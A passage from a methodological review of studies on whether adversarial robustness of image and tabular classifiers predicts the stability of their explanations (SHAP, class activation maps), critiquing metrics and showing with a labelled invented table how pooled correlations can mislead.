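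Rajhans and Khawarev dismiss the reversal on HIKARI-2021 as an artifact of the index. They point out that XGBoost's SHAP scores changed about ten times as much as the forest's, but more gradually as the attack grew. The tenfold gap could also be an artifact, because the forest's scores are measured in probability and XGBoost's in log-odds. At a probability of 0.9, a small change in log-odds is about eleven times the corresponding change in probability.

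They also retrained XGBoost on attacked phishing examples, which raised its robustness under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.001. Comparing the stability of its SHAP scores before and after retraining would have been a much better test, because it would have shown whether stability improves with robustness when the type of model stays the same. However, they don't report stability for the retrained models.

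### A robustness score that a fixed heatmap can win

Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, tested six class activation mapping (CAM) methods on ResNet-50, VGG19, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer. All but Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM use gradients. The input changes included Gaussian noise, speckle, blur, JPEG compression and attacks on the prediction. They used 1,000 images from each of five datasets.

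Their robustness score is consistency multiplied by responsiveness, and only consistency corresponds to explanation stability. Consistency measures how similar the ranking of image regions stays after a change that leaves the label the same. It uses rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Responsiveness measures how well this overlap distinguishes pictures whose label changed from those whose label did not, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

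A heatmap that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, so its score is 0.5, which is higher than the best result in the main comparison (0.481). With Gaussian noise on ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.419 on ResNet-50, 0.426 on VGG19, 0.428 on InceptionV3 and 0.468 on the transformer. Without separate values for consistency and responsiveness, we cannot tell whether the transformer's explanations were more stable or merely more responsive.

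Some of the published numbers are also doubtful. Sarkar and colleagues describe Eigen-CAM's heatmaps as almost unchanging, which should give a score near 0.5, but they report a score of 0.215 for Gaussian noise on ResNet-50. Their results for medium and high noise are identical to three decimal places for every method and every type of change. The study is therefore weak evidence about differences between networks, and it does not compare its scores with accuracy or adversarial accuracy.

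The table summarises what each study measured:

| Study | Accuracy | Classification robustness | Explanation method | Input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajhans and Khawarev | Yes | Yes | SHAP, without gradients | Attacks on the prediction |
| Repetto and colleagues | Yes | Only accuracy after natural changes | Mostly gradient-based | Speckle, other natural changes and explanation attacks |
| Kowsar and colleagues | Entry requirement only | No | Ten of eleven use gradients | Small changes, largest effect |
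| Sarkar and colleagues | No | No | Four of six use gradients | Random noise, other natural changes and attacks on the prediction |

Three of the four studies include vision transformers, but none tests a language model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* comes closer to measuring the relevant properties together, because it reports both adversarial accuracy and the stability of gradient-based explanations under Gaussian noise for the same networks. But it compares only three versions of each network, each trained differently.

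### How a correlation across models can mislead

Even a study that measured all three properties could find a strong correlation that doesn't help in choosing a model. The table shows six invented networks, and its last column gives the correlation between each network's explanations before and after adding noise.

| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Explanation stability |
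|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 75 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | Ordinary | 76 | 4 | 0.36 |
| C | Ordinary | 77 | 8 | 0.30 |
| D | Adversarial | 55 | 44 | 0.72 |
| E | Adversarial | 56 | 48 | 0.66 |
| F | Adversarial | 57 | 52 | 0.72 |

Across all six networks, adversarial accuracy and explanation stability have a correlation of 0.98, but within each training method the correlation is exactly zero. Networks D and F have equally stable explanations although their adversarial accuracies differ by eight points, and E's explanations are less stable than either's. One can tell a network's training method from its adversarial accuracy, and the training method accounts for nearly all the difference in stability.

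In the same table, accuracy and stability have a correlation of −0.99 across the pooled networks, but again zero within each training method. The pooled correlation is negative because adversarial training lowers accuracy and stabilises the explanations in this example. Making network C less accurate would not make its explanations more stable.

Huang and colleagues concluded that classification robustness and explanation robustness are strongly correlated by comparing networks trained with different methods. Such a comparison is useful for choosing a training method, but not for choosing between two adversarially trained networks.

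Chen and colleagues' TRADES series comes closer to testing this within one training method. Stronger adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy but hardly changed the share of the distance between explanations that remained after an attack. This resembles the invented table, but Chen and colleagues measured resistance to explanation attacks instead of stability under noise, and they seem to have used only one network per setting.

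Differences in architecture can confound these comparisons, as differences in training can. Kowsar and colleagues attribute differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, reasoning that both networks divide images into 32-pixel patches. But their supplement lists a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches for ImageNet. If they used that version, the networks differ in both training and patch size, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

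Adversarial training often shrinks gradients, so raw distances between explanations can correlate with adversarial accuracy even if the heatmaps look as unstable as before. Rescaling the explanations removes this effect, but it must be done so that one extreme pixel doesn't change all the other scores.

Pooling datasets can cause similar problems, especially if, as Kamath and colleagues report, adversarial training helps less on larger datasets. For a convincing test, researchers would use one dataset at a time and train several networks for each combination of architecture and training method. They would apply the same explanation method, noise and similarity score to every network, keep only inputs whose predictions did not change, and calculate the correlation within each group. If adversarial accuracy still predicted stability within groups, a developer could use it to choose between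 similar networks.
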